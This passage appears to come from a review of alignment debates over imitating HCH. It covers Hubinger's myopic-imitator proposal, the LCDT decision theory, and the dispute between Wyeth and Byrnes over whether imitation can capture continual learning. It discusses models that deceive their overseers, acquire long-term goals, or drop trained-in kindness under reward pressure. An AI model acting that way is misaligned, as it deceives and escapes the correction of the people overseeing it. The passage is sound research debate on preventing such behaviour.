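Engineers would then look for the model's ordinary mistakes and train them away. Since the model isn't deceptive, good behaviour in tests should carry over to similar situations. Hubinger expected the test to be the hardest part. His main candidate for the class was myopic agents, such as a model whose only goal is to give the answer closest to HCH's.

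Some readers pictured a tree of small myopic models. Hubinger replied that he was proposing a single model whose goal is to produce HCH's answer, but whose internals need not resemble HCH. The model would use its own search and planning to work out that answer, including deciding how best to use its computing time.

Yudkowsky compared the first step to putting a bell on a cat, since everything else would be easy if someone could do it. He asked how a myopic system could design a tiny machine that has to work correctly for hours or days. Such a design has far-reaching effects that someone must have chosen, whatever the designer's parts look like. A commenter, TekhneMakre, described this as a kind of conservation law: if a plan succeeds in bringing about particular distant effects, the AI must have reasoned about them. Yudkowsky and Hubinger both endorsed this. But Hubinger thought the model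 could reason about the distant future without having the goal of changing it, if it did so only to find out what HCH would answer.

Another commenter, dxu, tried to extend Yudkowsky's argument. If HCH would deceive people in some situation, dxu argued, an accurate imitation will too, and an imitation too crude to copy the deception is probably also too crude to copy the planning that makes HCH useful. Hubinger answered that engineers should choose a target that wouldn't deceive anyone, and that they need to imitate it only because running it is impractical.

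This leaves the question of whether HCH is such a target and is capable enough. Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to object that Hubinger had only moved the difficulty into HCH, which would turn out to be dangerous or, more likely, too weak. Hubinger agreed that it was probably too weak for something like designing these machines. He suggested using HCH to judge explanations instead of finding them. The model would look for the hypothesis with the highest value of

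HCH's prior probability for the hypothesis × probability of the data if the hypothesis is true

Suppose HCH gives one hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and another a probability of 0.2. The observed data is 10% likely under the first and 50% likely under the second. Multiplying the two numbers for each hypothesis gives 0.06 and 0.10, so the model outputs the second, even if nobody in HCH would have thought of it.

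Ngo asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to plan for the long term anyway and those goals seemed to him more natural than the goal of imitation. Hubinger conceded that ordinary training on imitation would most likely go wrong in some way like this. A commenter imagined copying a trustworthy man called Bob and running the copy for a million subjective years. Yudkowsky expected imperfect copies to come first and to kill everyone if people used them for vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaves like Bob isn't safe to amplify, and probably isn't even safe to train. This counts against an explicit simulation built from such models as much as against a direct search.

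By the end, Hubinger and TekhneMakre had narrowed their disagreement. TekhneMakre accepted that a model that aimed only to imitate someone honest would plausibly not deceive anyone, but thought such a model would be extremely unnatural, because imitating a person well requires it to manage its own thinking and reason about distant effects, which brings it close to pursuing goals of its own. Hubinger thought such models were natural enough, and that the real difficulty was getting training to produce one.

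### Would a safe imitator be easier to understand?

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* attempts to define one of these agents precisely. An ordinary causal decision-maker chooses the action whose effects it expects to be best. An LCDT agent does the same but ignores any effect that passes through another agent, so it sees no benefit in misleading someone. The post argues that such an agent could still be useful if its task is to simulate something like HCH, because it can directly improve the match between its own answer and HCH's.

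The post also argues that the agent's computation should be easier to understand than that of a model found by searching for HCH-like behaviour. A commenter objected that the agent only has to produce HCH's answer, so it might simulate a compressed, unreadable equivalent of the tree. The pressure for efficiency that makes trained models hard to read would affect the agent's simulation too. Someone else asked where the agent's model of HCH would come from. If engineers already have a runnable one, the agent does little more than repeat that model's output.

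A defender of LCDT replied that the simulator has no reason to hide how its simulation works, even if it simulates someone deceptive, but admitted that this was a very small comfort. Joe Collman raised a more basic problem. HCH consists of agents, so if an LCDT agent assumes that it can't influence agents, it will also assume that changes to its simulation can't affect the simulated people, and it will reason badly about them. He thought LCDT removed the incentive to deceive but was too broken to be useful.

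Explicit simulation avoids this problem because engineers, not the model, build the tree and decide what gets recorded. If they instead search for a good imitator, they get that record only if they require it, for example by making the model answer subquestions in separate calls. This brings back at least part of the computation needed to run the tree.

### Copying a person who learns

A copy in the tree has to imitate someone for 15 minutes or a day. In 2025, the alignment researcher Cole Wyeth proposed a method that needs much longer imitations. A person takes advice from a slightly more capable AI, under rules meant to ensure that no advice can harm them. A new model learns to imitate the person working with the adviser. That model then takes the person's place and gets a more capable adviser, and the process repeats. Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably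 safe.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that imitation captures what a person can do now but not how they learn over weeks and months. He argued that the system would permanently lose this ability to learn each time a model replaced a person. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too.

Byrnes proposed a test with chess. Engineers train AlphaZero until its rating reaches 2500, roughly grandmaster level. They then train an ordinary network on AlphaZero's whole development up to that point, freeze its weights, and ask it to keep improving to 3500. Wyeth agreed that current methods would fail, but he expected future imitators to succeed if they had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero.

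*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) develops the objection with the example of a program that learns an Atari game. The program may change its weights a million times, and an imitator with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effects of all these changes in its temporary activations. By the same reasoning, a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new field of mathematics, but not the month of study in between. To find the right learning method by imitation, training would have to search through many learning methods and run each for a long time. According to Byrnes, even ambitious searches of this kind have covered only about 100 bits' worth of choices.

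Byrnes illustrates this with a language model that has never seen linear algebra. It gets several textbooks on the subject in its context window and unlimited space for notes. He predicts that it would fail on hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, and the model has to make sense of the whole subject again, with the same weights, each time it produces a word. Its notes are only more text that it has to interpret in the same way. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote this in March 2026.

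One commenter thought notes could do more. Within a single pass, information moves only upward through the network's layers, so the model can build only so many ideas on top of one another. But when it writes down a conclusion, the next pass can start from it. With enough training, a model might learn to write explanations that its lower layers can use immediately. Others pointed to methods that turn a document directly into small changes to a model's weights. Byrnes didn't count these as learning, by which he means building new ways of understanding on top of earlier ones.

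Another commenter cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a network imitated the training history of a program learning to control simulated robots. The network then seemed to improve faster than the program had. Byrnes asked whether the network ever did better than anything in its training data, since someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent may need only two, without having learned how to learn. The commenter conceded that the paper's graph didn't answer the question.

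Wyeth thought that fairly small changes to current methods, such as occasional training on a model's own reasoning, might be enough. He also clarified that if engineers had a good method for continual learning, they could use imitation to adjust it until the model learned as a particular person does. Byrnes then asked why they would need the rest of Wyeth's plan if they could run a million copies of Joe at 100 times normal speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth answered that nobody knows what a faithful imitation of someone after 1,000 years would be, that shorter imitations would be expensive, and that people would eventually want abilities beyond a human's. He has since come to doubt his plan for a different reason: it is hard to limit how much computation an adviser has done, because a language model can store the results of a huge amount of it during training.

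Developers have been optimistic about continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Byrnes doesn't rule out a solution, but expects the learning to come from something other than imitation, which would weaken the argument that imitation is safe. For example, if a Pac-Man program first imitates players who are kind to the ghosts and then trains to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind.

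The people in HCH don't study for months, so the copies in a tree of short consultations don't need to be able to either. But if Byrnes is right about notes, the copies can't work with ideas that none of them understood at the start. This is Yudkowsky's objection about Hessian-free optimisation, applied to models. Iterated amplification might avoid the problem, because it changes X's weights after every round and might turn the tree's discoveries into knowledge that X has from the start. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models can teach itself new concepts this way. In an explicit simulation, engineers could also retrain the copies on what the tree has found. But once the copies know things that no person knows, engineers can no longer check them by asking a person the same question.
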